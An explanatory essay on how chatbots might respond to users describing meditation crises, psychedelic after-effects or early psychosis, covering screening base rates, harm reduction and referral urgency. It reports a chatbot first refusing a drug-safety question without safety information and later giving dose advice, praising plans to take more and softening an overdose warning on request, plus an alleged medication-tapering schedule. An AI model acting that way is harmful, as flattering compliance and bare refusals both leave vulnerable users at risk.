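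Estimates of how common psychotic experiences are differ partly because of how researchers ask about them. *CONCORDANCE BETWEEN SELF-REPORT AT INTERVIEW-BASED RATINGS OF PSYCHOTIC EXPERIENCES IN PRE-ADOLESCENCE* (Rimvall, Gundersen and colleagues, 2018) reports that questionnaires find them in 21% to 66% of children, and interviews in 10% to 23%. An interviewer can ask what a child meant by "yes". A chatbot can ask a user the same kind of question, but if it reacts to the first message without asking, it is relying on something closer to a questionnaire.

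Broadly worded questions about psychotic-like experiences also count ordinary suspicion. In *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, 56.7% of Canadian doctors in training reported at least one such experience in the past three months. Nearly a third had felt that people were dropping hints or saying things with a double meaning, which can happen in any workplace. Only 1.3% reached the questionnaire's cut-off for a possible psychotic disorder.

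*Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review* (Staines, Healy and colleagues, 2022) reports that psychotic experiences are transient in about 80% of people. Adolescents who have them are about four times as likely as others to develop a psychotic disorder later, but the risk is still small. If the risk for other adolescents were 0.5%, theirs would be 2%.

Many traditions expect or value states that a doctor might call symptoms. In *Progress or Pathology?*, Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020) analysed interviews with the 60 Western Buddhists from *The varieties of contemplative experience* and 32 meditation experts. Some Theravāda teachers described a stage in which the body seems to dissolve, followed by one of terror, as progress towards insight. Tibetan Buddhists used the word *nyams* for passing experiences that can include hearing voices or feeling eaten by demons, and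 regarded them as natural. Christian beliefs can also be mistaken for symptoms. A spiritual care worker in *Exploration of Roles and Contribution of Spiritual Care Practitioners in Mental Health* recalled a Pentecostal patient whose beliefs looked like psychosis to others but were normal in his church.

Some frightening beliefs are true. For *Using discordant twin methods to investigate an environmentally mediated pathway*, interviewers asked British 18-year-olds whether they had ever thought they were being "watched, followed or spied on", and a teenager with a stalker could truthfully say yes. The interviewers asked for details, which helps, but a model working from one sentence may not ask. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026), the model's instructions give "I know they are monitoring my email" as an example of a persecutory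 delusion, though an employee whose company reads staff email could truthfully write the same sentence.

Some people's unusual experiences come from an undiagnosed physical illness. *Emerging Psychosis and the Family* describes brain disease as a rare cause of psychotic symptoms in young people, but still calls brain imaging necessary in a first episode. A chatbot that assumes the cause is psychological could delay that imaging.

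Labels can also keep people away from care. In interviews for *'Schizophrenia is a dirty word'*, three people said they had recognized their symptoms as schizophrenia but avoided help because they feared the diagnosis. One had been "too scared to tell the doctors what my real symptoms were". Clinicians also doubt some schizophrenia diagnoses. Of the 175 surveyed for *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis* (Tzur Bitan, Grossman Giron and colleagues, 2018), 53% had come across diagnoses they thought were wrong. This isn't a rate of misdiagnosis, since it would include any clinician who had seen even one such case.

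Chatbot users have made similar complaints. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, objects that an Anthropic safety instruction for long chats turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic. As an opinion piece, it can't show how often this happened. Anthropic seems to have recognized the danger, because an instruction quoted in Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders* tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality.

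### Spiritual emergency and emergent phenomena

According to Lindahl and colleagues, Stanislav and Christina Grof thought that mainstream psychology wrongly treated unusual states of consciousness as illness. The Grofs identified ten kinds of spiritual emergency, including the awakening of *kuṇḍalinī*, an energy in Indian tradition that people feel as heat streaming up the spine. They believed that such states gave access to real and sacred knowledge, and would heal the person only if medication did not suppress them.

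Sandilands and Ingram (2024) make a more modest case in *Documenting and defining emergent phenomenology*. They prefer the term "emergent phenomena" because it takes no position on what the experiences ultimately are. From 50 publications covering more than 30,000 people, they compiled an inventory that runs from brighter colours and uncontrollable laughter to a sense of being possessed. They accept that the boundary between the extreme cases and mental disorder is unclear. They argue that doctors can't draw it well because nobody has properly described to them what the various traditions consider normal, and that a new medical specialty may be needed.

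The gap in medical knowledge is real, but the inventory can't show how many of the people in it were ill. Sandilands and Ingram also chose the publications by hand, and both belong to Emergence Benefactors, a charity that supports research in this field. IMHU's *Emergence Phenomena* (2025), which praises their paper, acknowledges a grant from the same charity.

The spiritual emergency movement influenced the DSM. Since its fourth edition, the manual has included a category called "Religious or Spiritual Problem", for difficulties that deserve a clinician's attention but are not disorders. Its wording mostly concerns loss of faith, conversion and the questioning of values, so it fits unusual experiences such as seeing lights less well.

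Notes elsewhere in the DSM are more useful. According to one, people may report hearing voices during some religious ceremonies, but the voices don't usually persist and most of the community doesn't find them abnormal. According to another, feelings of unreality brought on deliberately in meditation are not a disorder, but some people lose control of these states and come to fear them.

The main psychiatric objection is that a spiritual label can delay treatment. One meditator told Lindahl and colleagues that he had resisted a mental health diagnosis for years because "I always just thought I needed more practice". A fellow practitioner told another meditator that her debilitating flashbacks of childhood abuse were part of her purification. These accounts show that such delays happen, but not how often. Doctors can be slow to recognize psychosis even when no spiritual label is involved.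 In *Onset of schizophrenia diagnoses in a large clinical cohort*, about 57% of 26,163 people diagnosed with schizophrenia had first received a different diagnosis, though some of those earlier diagnoses may have been right at the time.

Supporters of the spiritual view cite studies that compare spiritual emergency with psychosis. According to *Spontaneous Spiritual Awakenings*, people in the two states differ in how much they speak and in their levels of depression, anxiety and stress. But a difference between group averages can't establish which group one person belongs to, and a person can belong to both. One person interviewed by Lindahl and colleagues described the same year as both a bipolar episode and a *kuṇḍalinī* awakening.

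Lindahl and colleagues found that teachers often avoided the dispute over what an experience meant by asking whether the person needed help. A student who hasn't slept for days should stop the retreat, whatever the experience means. People within these traditions also recognize that practice can go wrong. A mentor told one man with panic attacks and constant tension that he had "Zen sickness", and the man found acupuncture and medication helpful. Whether someone needs help is also a much easier question for a chatbot, which has no way to determine whether a vision was sacred.

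### What clinicians look for

Clinicians and experienced teachers look at several features together to tell unusual experience from psychosis, because no single feature separates the two. Only some of these features are visible in a chat.

| Feature | Less worrying | More worrying | In a text conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Fear that the person can sit with | Terror that overwhelms them or lasts for days | Visible if the person describes it |
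| Function | Still works, eats and sees friends | Stops doing these things | Only if the person reports it |
| Control | Ends when the person stops meditating | Continues or grows afterwards | A question may reveal it |
| Fixity of belief | "It felt as if..." | "I know that...", whatever the evidence | Partly visible, and worth asking about |
| Sleep | Normal, or poor for a night or two | Very little for several nights | Only if the person reports it |
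| Speech | Describes odd things clearly | Loses the thread or makes no sense | Visible, but typing can mislead |
| Change from usual self | Friends notice little, or are pleased | Friends or family are alarmed | Mostly invisible |

Every row has exceptions. The London man with the "billion-pound brain" was euphoric during his mania, so a lack of distress can be misleading. Some meditators had felt uncontrollable energy in their bodies for years and believed that at least some meditation traditions would consider this normal. Function can also be hard to judge. After returning from a retreat, one person saw a traffic light change and had to work out what the colour meant. That person might have told a chatbot that everything was fine apart from some trouble concentrating. Another hit seven parked cars because distances looked wrong, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital.

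How firmly someone holds a belief is probably the most useful sign in a text conversation, because a chatbot can ask how sure they are. But people can be partly convinced. One meditator knew his experience was "fucking crazy" while another part of him "was kind of believing it".

Disorganized writing can be a sign of psychosis, but it can also come from tiredness, alcohol, writing in a second language or bad dictation software. A chatbot also can't see the restlessness, altered breathing or poor eye contact that one clinician and meditation teacher watched for. To judge whether someone has changed, it would need to know what they were like before. Saved conversations might help a little, but if they are mostly about chemistry homework, they reveal little about the person's temperament. The chatbot can ask whether family or friends have noticed a change, but someone losing touch with reality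 may misjudge or hide what others have noticed.

Researchers have hardly tested the features proposed for telling unusual experience apart from psychosis. *Kundalini phenomenology as expansion of perceptual capacity* hypothesizes that people can enter and leave contemplative states at will, know that they are having an experience, and function better afterwards. Lindahl and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared psychiatric patients with mystics described in old books, whose experiences tended to be more positive.

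The features also don't settle every case. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes William, a British father who came to believe that a force was guiding him through YouTube recommendations and phone glitches. He took a holiday advertisement as a sign, and when his boss refused him unpaid leave, he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened there, which confused him, and he began looking for more signs about what to do next. Treasure presents him as an example of a spiritual belief that the press would wrongly call "AI psychosis". She may be right, since people have always left jobs because of a calling. But he had lost his income, and he kept looking for signs after one had led to nothing significant. Treasure's account comes from a conversation in a café, and a clinician would also want to know how he was sleeping and what his family thought.

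### Why most alarms would be false

A company could try to use an automatic detector to tell unusual experience apart from emerging psychosis. The main difficulty is that emergencies are rare among chatbot users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A detector that flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity) would flag 630 of the 700 affected users. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6%, would be right.

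| Share affected | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 100% | 99% | 700 | 9,993 | 7% |
| 0.07% | 90% | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.07% | 90% | 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.7% | 90% | 99% | 6,300 | 9,930 | 39% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

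Reducing false alarms or screening a group in which more people are ill greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, while catching every true case barely raises it. OpenAI similarly compares its own system to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. A detector with 99% specificity could not have produced the 0.07% estimate by a simple count, because it would have flagged more than 1% of users. OpenAI's system must therefore make far fewer false alarms than the one assumed here, or the company must correct for them.

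Checking every message would falsely flag more healthy users than checking each user once. If each message from a healthy user had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of healthy users would trigger at least one within 100 messages (1 − 0.99^100).

Daniel is more likely than a random user to be developing psychosis. Suppose that 10% of people who write about hidden messages and four hours of sleep are in its early stages. The last row of the table then suggests that a flag on Daniel would be right 91% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the healthy people in this group write about the same things, so the detector would wrongly flag them more often than other healthy users. If its specificity fell to 70% among them, only a quarter of the flags would be right.

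### How well do real classifiers do?

Actual tests fall well short of 99% specificity. Staines and colleagues cite a comparison of a psychiatric questionnaire with clinical interviews. The questionnaire had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 77.1%, and only 26.8% of the people it flagged had psychotic experiences.

Shimgekar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize delusion-related language in Reddit posts. On a test set with about equal numbers of delusion-related and other posts, 94% of its flags were right, and it caught 88% of the delusion-related posts. The 94% depended on that even mix as well as on the classifier. These results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the other posts. With the same error rates among a million users, 700 of them affected, it would flag about 616 of the 700 and 56,000 others, so about 1% of its flags would be right.

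Language models can do much worse. Aquilina and colleagues asked the four open models in their simulations to judge whether the user was deluded. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not deluded, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Qwen3-30B-A3B did best, scoring 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The researchers did not test the larger commercial models this way, and those may be considerably better.

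Some of the error comes from the text itself. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared a model's labels for users' chat messages with the majority view of three human raters. A third of the messages the model labelled delusional were not delusional according to the human majority, and the model missed a fifth of those that were. But the raters agreed with one another only moderately (0.53 out of a possible 1), so their majority view was not a firm standard for judging the model.

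Clear definitions can prevent some false alarms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a classifier instructed to ignore jokes, fiction and commonly held beliefs such as astrology and the major religions. This avoids flagging most believers, but a model may still classify a belief as uncommon even if everyone in a small church or on a Tibetan retreat holds it.

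### Replies that are safe under either reading

The response to an alarm should be milder when the alarm is less certain. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a question about sleep. In the first example, 9,993 people would read a question they didn't need. If the system instead locked their accounts or told them they were psychotic, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit to the other 630.

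*Position* (2025), a paper against over-cautious health answers, argues that developers can reduce unnecessary alarm for vulnerable people without making anyone else less safe. This claim is wrong for a fixed detector, because raising the threshold for an alarm makes it miss more cases. The claim is more plausible for a chatbot's replies, since the chatbot can often choose one that helps whether or not the person is ill.

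Suppose a woman named Leila writes after a ten-day retreat. On the sixth day, her body seemed to dissolve into vibrating particles, and then she was terrified for an hour. She asks whether she is awakening or losing her mind. A good reply might read:

> That sounds intense, and I can see why you want to know what it was. Some Buddhist teachers describe a feeling of dissolving, followed by fear, as a stage of long practice. Strain or lack of sleep can also make people feel unreal and afraid, and I can't tell from a message what happened to you. How have you been sleeping since, and are you managing things like work, meals and driving? Has anyone close to you said you seem different? For the next few days, I'd skip meditation, sleep and eat regularly, and put off any big decisions. If this keeps happening when you aren't meditating, or you can't sleep, I'd see a doctor and mention the retreat.

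Pausing means Leila loses a few days of practice if she is well, but if she is becoming ill, she gets more rest and stops something that may be making her worse. Her answers matter more than the label she had in mind. The chatbot can drop the subject if she is sleeping eight hours and is back at work, but she needs help quickly if she is sleeping two hours and feels chosen to teach the world.

The same approach works for a man who thinks someone is following him home. The chatbot can ask what he saw, and suggest that he travel with a friend, report it to the police and not confront anyone. These steps protect him if he is being followed, and if he isn't, they bring in other people who can see how he is doing and make it less likely that a stranger gets hurt. The chatbot could have told William that recommendations are based largely on what he had already watched, and that it would be wise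 to keep his job until he had discussed the trip with someone he trusted.

Some replies are safe under only one interpretation of a person's experience. Telling Leila that she is awakening and should avoid medication might please her if she is well, but could be disastrous if she is manic. Telling her that she is psychotic would frighten her needlessly if she is well, and might make her hide her symptoms if she is ill.

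The safer replies don't require a diagnosis. Sleeping two hours a night is a reason to see a doctor whether the cause is mania, a drug or a physical illness. But leaving out the diagnosis should not make the problem sound minor. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply clearly states that no aircraft can do this and names no disorder, but it attributes the feeling to stress and suggests a doctor only "if these thoughts keep scaring you". Someone who believes that an outside force is putting thoughts into his head should see a doctor even if he is no longer scared.

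## What can harm reduction offer, and where does it fail in a chatbot?

Leila was advised to sleep, eat, skip meditation and put off big decisions, which would help whether she was well or ill. Drug services call this approach harm reduction, which means helping people lower the risks of what they are doing or going through without requiring them to stop first. It suits conditions with thin clinical consensus because much of it doesn't depend on a diagnosis, but it was developed by people who could see the person they were helping.

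### Origin and principles

Harm reduction took shape in the 1980s, when shared needles were spreading hepatitis and HIV. A drug users' union in Amsterdam started one of the first needle exchanges in 1984, where people could get clean needles without having to give up heroin. Later services added drug testing and naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose.

*Harm Reduction and Safety in Recreational Psychedelic Use*, Siddiqi's guide for clinicians, defines harm reduction as care without judgement or coercion that reduces the bad effects of a behaviour "without necessarily extinguishing it". The doctor can still tell a patient that not taking LSD is safer. If the patient is going to take it anyway, Siddiqi recommends discussing a familiar place, trusted company and ideally a sober, experienced "trip sitter" who stays until the drug wears off. The patient should also remove any guns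 from the home, plan whom to call in a crisis, and spend time with supportive people in the following days.

### Help during a psychedelic crisis

Some music festivals have a quiet space where volunteers look after people having a frightening trip. A volunteer typically sits with the person, offers water and a blanket, and listens without arguing about what they are seeing. Medical staff take over if the person is physically ill or in danger.

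There is little research on whether this works. Dutton, North and colleagues (2025), in *Harm reduction practises for users of psychedelic drugs*, reviewed 27 papers, of which only four concerned an intervention. One study of 176 visitors evaluated Kosmicare, a service at the Boom Festival in Portugal. About half of the episodes resolved within five hours of arrival, and visitors were less distressed afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and Dutton and colleagues acknowledge that time alone could explain the improvement. An LSD trip usually lasts 8 to 12 hours, so a visitor who arrives partway through will often feel better within five hours even without help.

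Another of the four papers evaluated the Fireside Project, an American telephone line on which trained peers talk to people during or after a trip. Of the callers who responded, 65.9% said the call had calmed their distress, and 29.3% said they might have been harmed without it. These figures are callers' own guesses about the call's effect, again with no comparison group. Still, they suggest that a helper doesn't always have to be there in person.

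Much of this help consists of keeping someone safe until the drug wears off. Daniel took LSD six weeks ago, so his chatbot can't tell him that the static and the messages will be gone by morning.

### Help from people who have been through it

People whose meditation has gone wrong can also turn to others with the same experience. Cheetah House, an American non-profit, runs support groups and individual consultations for them. A helper listens, explains that other meditators have had similar trouble, and may suggest pausing practice in favour of exercise, company and ordinary chores. There seems to be no controlled trial of this kind of support. Peers can also mislead, as when a fellow practitioner described one meditator's flashbacks of childhood abuse as purification.

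Hearing-voices groups began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s, after a patient persuaded her psychiatrist, Marius Romme, to take her voices seriously as an experience. Members meet regularly to compare what their voices say, what sets them off and how they cope, for example by telling the voices to wait until seven in the evening. Members don't have to accept a medical explanation or any other. The evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews in which members credit the groups with helping them. These studies have no comparison group, and they probably miss people who left because the meetings didn't help.

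A chatbot that copied the groups' openness to every explanation could do harm. If Daniel told a group that the trails carry messages, the others might accept that he believes it, but one would probably blame the drug and another would describe having once believed something similar. They would also see him again the following week. When a chatbot accepts his explanation, no one else in the conversation can offer a different one.

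A chatbot also has no experience of its own to share. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 people who use peer-run services in New Jersey. Peer specialists use their own history of mental illness to support others. The participants saw some uses for a language model working alongside a peer specialist, but they worried that its generic suggestions would not fit local circumstances. They also worried that it would disturb the trust between the specialist and the person being supported, and erode the authority of lived experience. The workshops gathered opinions about a proposed tool and did not measure the results of using one.

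### What carries over to text

A chatbot can copy the tone of a good trip sitter. It can write calmly, ask what is happening now, and skip the lecture about drugs, since someone who expects a telling-off may not say what they took.

People in the studies that Dutton and colleagues reviewed eased difficult trips by changing the music, moving to another place or going outside. A chatbot can ask when the person last slept and suggest dimming the lights, drinking some water, eating something plain and asking a flatmate to sit nearby.

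Pausing drugs and intensive practice removes two suspected causes with little downside. But this advice must not extend to prescribed medicines, because stopping some of them suddenly is dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. A chatbot that recommends a break from drugs should therefore also tell the person to keep taking prescribed medicine until they have spoken to a doctor.

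Finally, a chatbot can suggest postponing large decisions. Resigning, moving out or giving away savings can nearly always wait two weeks.

All of this is reasonable, but nobody has tested whether it works when a chatbot delivers it.

### What a sitter can do and a chatbot can't

A text chatbot can judge someone's state only from what they type, and people who are very intoxicated may describe their condition poorly. A sitter can see that someone's lips are blue, that they have wandered towards a road, or that they are laughing while describing something terrible. A helper on the telephone can hear slurred speech or laboured breathing.

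A sitter also stays with the person, while an ordinary chatbot only responds to messages. When a caller to a helpline falls silent, the helpline worker notices and can try to get help. A chatbot user who stops typing may have fallen asleep, lost interest or stopped breathing, and the chatbot will not check. A company could add a timed check-in that alerts a friend the user has chosen, but the friend would still have to be awake and close enough to help.

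Sitters also judge when to stop being agreeable. In Virdi's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, Joshua White, founder of the Fireside Project, says that validation is part of harm reduction but is sometimes "actually dangerous", and that a person has a sense of when. Chatbots are poor at this because they tend to agree with users.

Comparing a chatbot with an ideal sitter is a little unfair, because few people have such a sitter. Siddiqi cites a survey of people who had a difficult experience on psilocybin. A quarter had taken it alone, and only 2.7% had a trusted, sober guide with experience of supporting others. For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is having no sitter. White thinks that someone with extreme social anxiety might find a machine comforting. But having a chatbot could make people more willing to take drugs alone, and nobody seems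 to have studied whether it does.

### The death of Sam Nelson

Some people already use chatbots as trip sitters, keeping a conversation open while a drug takes effect. Nobody knows how many do. The best-documented case is that of Sam Nelson, a psychology student in California who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes 18 months of his ChatGPT logs, which his mother gave to reporters.

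In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold substance would produce a strong high, explaining that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused and referred him to a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then", and closed the window.

Over the following months, ChatGPT stopped refusing and began giving Nelson specific advice on amounts, suggesting playlists and openly encouraging him. During one drug episode, Nelson wrote that he would probably keep texting because he was stuck in a loop of asking questions, and ChatGPT told him to "keep texting away". Nearly ten hours later, he proposed taking more the next time, and ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Harm reduction would have meant questioning that plan. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm reduction educator, told Virdi it is a misconception that workers in the field can safely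 advise people on doses.

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend typed on his account that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly replied that his life was in danger and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers moved away from that warning. Someone using Nelson's account reported a new symptom and asked ChatGPT to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned a possible cause but said the symptom was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have replied that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers and that the worry was justified.

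On his last night, Nelson, who had been drinking, asked ChatGPT whether one drug would relieve a side effect of another. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and should not include other depressants such as alcohol, but it also suggested an amount and offered further help.

His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and want the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the parents' lawyers alleges that ChatGPT gave no warning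 that the mixture could be fatal. The log, as SFGATE describes it, does contain a warning that the mixture was dangerous, so part of the dispute may be whether that warning was strong enough, especially next to advice on how much to take.

The log isn't enough to show that Nelson would have lived without ChatGPT. He was already using drugs heavily, he did not follow the warning about alcohol, and SFGATE reports that he may have taken something stronger than what he named. He had also started to get help and had visited a clinic with his mother the day before. But the log does show that the chatbot failed in opposite ways, first by refusing without offering any safety information and later by helping him plan.

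### Refuse or inform?

The case for refusing rests on doubts that general chatbots can be made safe. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE there was "zero chance" of making them safe, because companies train these models on everything on the internet, including falsehoods. A model that answers carefully at first may also give careless answers several hours later, as ChatGPT did with Nelson. It is also easier to test whether a chatbot firmly refuses than whether it gives only the safe part of an answer.

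Two legal proposals from 2026 take the other side. The first would hold chatbots to duties that some American courts have placed on pharmacists:

- **Warn when you already have the information.** In a 2002 Illinois case, a pharmacy's computer flagged that a customer was allergic to a prescribed drug. The pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her or her doctor. The court found a narrow duty to warn.
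- **Don't ignore a pattern.** In 1994 Indiana's highest court held that pharmacists must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a customer gets through them unreasonably fast.
- **Don't give half the information.** In a 2002 Massachusetts case, a pharmacy had handed out a short list of side effects that left out a serious one. Having chosen to give warnings, it was liable for the omission.

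These duties fit the Nelson case closely. Nelson had told ChatGPT what he had taken. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT had stored background on his substance abuse. And a reader who gets a warning with an amount may assume that taking that amount is safe.

The comparison with a pharmacist has limits. A pharmacist knows what is in the bottle and can call the doctor who prescribed it, while a chatbot has to rely on a user's guess about a drug bought from a stranger. Pharmacists also present themselves as professionals. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) notes that companies may not promote a general chatbot for health care even though the public uses it that way.

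The second proposal, the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, bases its standard for chatbots on what doctors may do. A doctor in the United States can't prescribe LSD but can counsel a patient who takes it, and the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends education on safer drug use. Similarly, a chatbot would explain risks and interactions, refuse to help anyone obtain or make drugs, and refer people to addiction specialists and harm reduction services. Developers would train it to distinguish questions about safety from requests for help with drug use.

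Nelson's first message shows how difficult that last step is, because he asked both how to get very high and how to avoid an overdose. A chatbot could handle this by applying the same rule to every user. It could explain which kinds of drug are dangerous together, what an overdose looks like and when to call an ambulance, but not how much to take for a stronger effect. The chatbot wouldn't have to guess the user's motives, but the rule works only if the model still follows it ten hours into a conversation.

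Both proposals oppose surveillance of individual users because it would put people off asking. This opposition is hard to reconcile with a duty to notice patterns, which requires remembering some of what a person said before. The pharmacist proposal would limit the duty to what the user has already told the chatbot and have companies keep only the data needed for immediate safety.

A chatbot built only for drug questions might keep to such limits better. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes Drugbot, which the British charity Cranstoun developed with the digital health company Substancy. Drugbot doesn't discuss buying or making drugs and gives no independent advice on medical detox or medication. If a user mentions signs of overdose risk, a wound or a first injection, it is designed to steer them to human support. Cranstoun's Paige Hoe calls it "the doorway, not the destination",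 but Filter gives no figures on how many users go on to human support.

### Does refusal push people to worse sources?

Both legal proposals assume that people refused by a chatbot will turn to less reliable sources. The Petrie-Flom proposal states this as fact without data. There appears to be no published study of how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where the people they refuse go next, or whether those people come to more harm than people who get an answer.

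The indirect evidence is mixed. Dutton and colleagues found that people who take psychedelics consult friends, online forums, their own experience and academic papers, and are less likely to ask doctors or trust government information. A user refused by a chatbot could therefore plausibly turn to a forum, but the forum wouldn't necessarily be worse. Experienced users there may correct a dangerous answer, which can't happen in a private chat. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health told Filter about a 2024 study in which clinicians rated chatbot answers to real questions from recovery forums. The clinicians often found the answers warm and of high quality, but some answers endorsed detoxing at home when medical supervision was essential, and some gave incorrect helplines.

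After the chatbot first refused him, Nelson returned to it and, in later conversations, rephrased his questions until he got an answer. The logs don't record where else he looked. His case suggests that a bare refusal may also teach a person to disguise the next question, which removes the details a chatbot would need to recognize danger.

Needle exchanges and naloxone, which supporters of informing people also cite, have good evidence behind them. But they provide equipment, usually through a person who can answer questions and notice how someone is doing, so their success is weak evidence that a chatbot's written information would help.

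A company could test the claim directly by randomly giving people who ask about drug risks either a plain refusal with a referral, or the same referral with warning signs and reasons to call an ambulance. Neither response would include doses. A week later, researchers would ask those who had agreed to take part where they had looked next and what they had done. If half of the refused group turned to an unreliable source, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% in the other group. Detecting a difference in overdoses would take far more people, because overdoses are much rarer.

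The claim is plausible but will remain unproven until someone runs such a study. The better argument for giving safety information is that it is useful in itself. Unlike a bare refusal, it can teach a person the signs of an overdose, which they can act on wherever they go next.

### What this means for Daniel

Most of the advice that transfers to text would suit Daniel whatever the cause of his symptoms.

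| Advice | If he has HPPD | If psychosis or mania is starting | If it is mainly fear and lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no more psychedelics, and no cannabis | Gives the symptoms a better chance to clear | Removes possible triggers | Avoids another frightening experience |
| Pause meditation | Leaves less time for watching the static | Removes another possible trigger | May ease the feeling of unreality |
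| Keep a regular bedtime and put the phone away | Makes the symptoms easier to bear | May slow things down, since lost sleep can feed both | Treats a likely cause |
| Eat regular meals and spend time with someone he trusts | Gives him something else to attend to | Someone can notice if he gets worse | Makes the nights less frightening |
| Put off large decisions | Costs little | Prevents choices he may regret | Costs little |

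He should also avoid driving while he is this short of sleep and seeing trails. He still needs to see the doctor today or tomorrow, even if he does all of this. If he is becoming manic, he may be unable to sleep even with a sensible bedtime, and a few better nights could tempt him to cancel the appointment.

The harder test comes if Daniel decides that a small dose of LSD would make the messages clearer, and asks how much to take. The usual harm reduction advice for a healthy adult is to start with a low dose in good company. For Daniel, that could sound like permission to do the thing most likely to make him worse. A reply might read:

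> I'm asking you not to take any LSD, even a little. You've had six weeks of static, you're barely sleeping, and you've begun to wonder about messages. Another trip could make all of that worse, so I won't suggest an amount. What are you hoping it would tell you? Could you ask someone you trust to come over tonight, and tell them you're thinking about this? If you do take something, it's safer to have someone sober stay with you, even after it wears off, and to tell them about the messages beforehand. They should call an ambulance if you have trouble breathing, can't be woken or start trying to do something dangerous.

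The second half of the reply admits that Daniel might take the LSD anyway, and a strict opponent of drug use would object to that. Leaving it out would make the message simpler, but if he went ahead, he would be more likely to take the drug alone. The reply doesn't help him with the trip itself. Its main purpose is to get another person into the room who can do the things a chatbot can't.

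## When should a model refer someone on, and to whom?

Daniel's chatbot has advised him to see a doctor today or tomorrow and to ask someone he trusts to come over. That advice suits his current condition. Tomorrow would be too late if the trails began ordering him to hurt himself. If only the static remained, telling him to go today would alarm him needlessly. To refer him well, a chatbot has to judge how urgent his problem is as well as know which services exist.

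### Four levels of urgency

No clinical guideline seems to cover referral by chatbots, so the best guide is what doctors do. NICE asks doctors in England to arrange an urgent specialist assessment if they suspect mania or think a patient is a danger to themselves or others. It also asks them to refer without delay anyone who is distressed, is coping less well than before, and has possible early symptoms of psychosis. The table applies the same reasoning to someone writing to a chatbot.

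| How soon | Signs | Whom to contact |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Intends to harm themselves or someone else; hears voices ordering harm; is confused about where they are or what day it is; has a fever or seizure along with a changed mental state; can't eat, drink or keep out of danger | Emergency number or emergency department |
| Within a day or so | Several nights of little sleep with rising energy; a strange belief that grows firmer by the day; has suddenly stopped a prescribed medicine | Same-day doctor, urgent mental health line or crisis team |
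| Within a week or two | Odd ideas they can still question; hears or sees things now and then; is falling behind at work or college; visual symptoms or unreality lasting for weeks | Family doctor, early-intervention service, eye doctor or neurologist |
| In their own time | A puzzling or upsetting experience, but they sleep, cope and can doubt it | Peer group, experienced meditation teacher or support line |

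The most urgent sign determines the level of referral. Hearing a voice is an emergency when the voice tells a man to step into traffic, especially if he feels he has to obey, but not when it tells him to put the kettle on. The London man with the "billion-pound brain" had hardly slept for six nights, so he probably reached the second level days before his partner took him to hospital.

Early-intervention services specialize in first episodes of psychosis. They typically combine medication, talking therapy, family support and help with returning to work or study. England's standard is that at least 60% of people start treatment within two weeks of referral. In the United States, these services are called "coordinated specialty care", and access depends heavily on where a person lives. Many clinics also see people who are only at risk. About a quarter of those they judge to be at high risk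 develop psychosis within three years, so a chatbot can tell a frightened user that having an appointment does not mean they have psychosis or will develop it.

Peer support suits people at the lowest level and can also help those waiting for an appointment. It shouldn't delay a medical assessment for someone who needs one.

### What delay costs

The duration of untreated psychosis is the time between the first clear psychotic symptoms and the start of treatment. In RAISE, a trial at 34 American clinics, it was more than 74 weeks for half of the patients.

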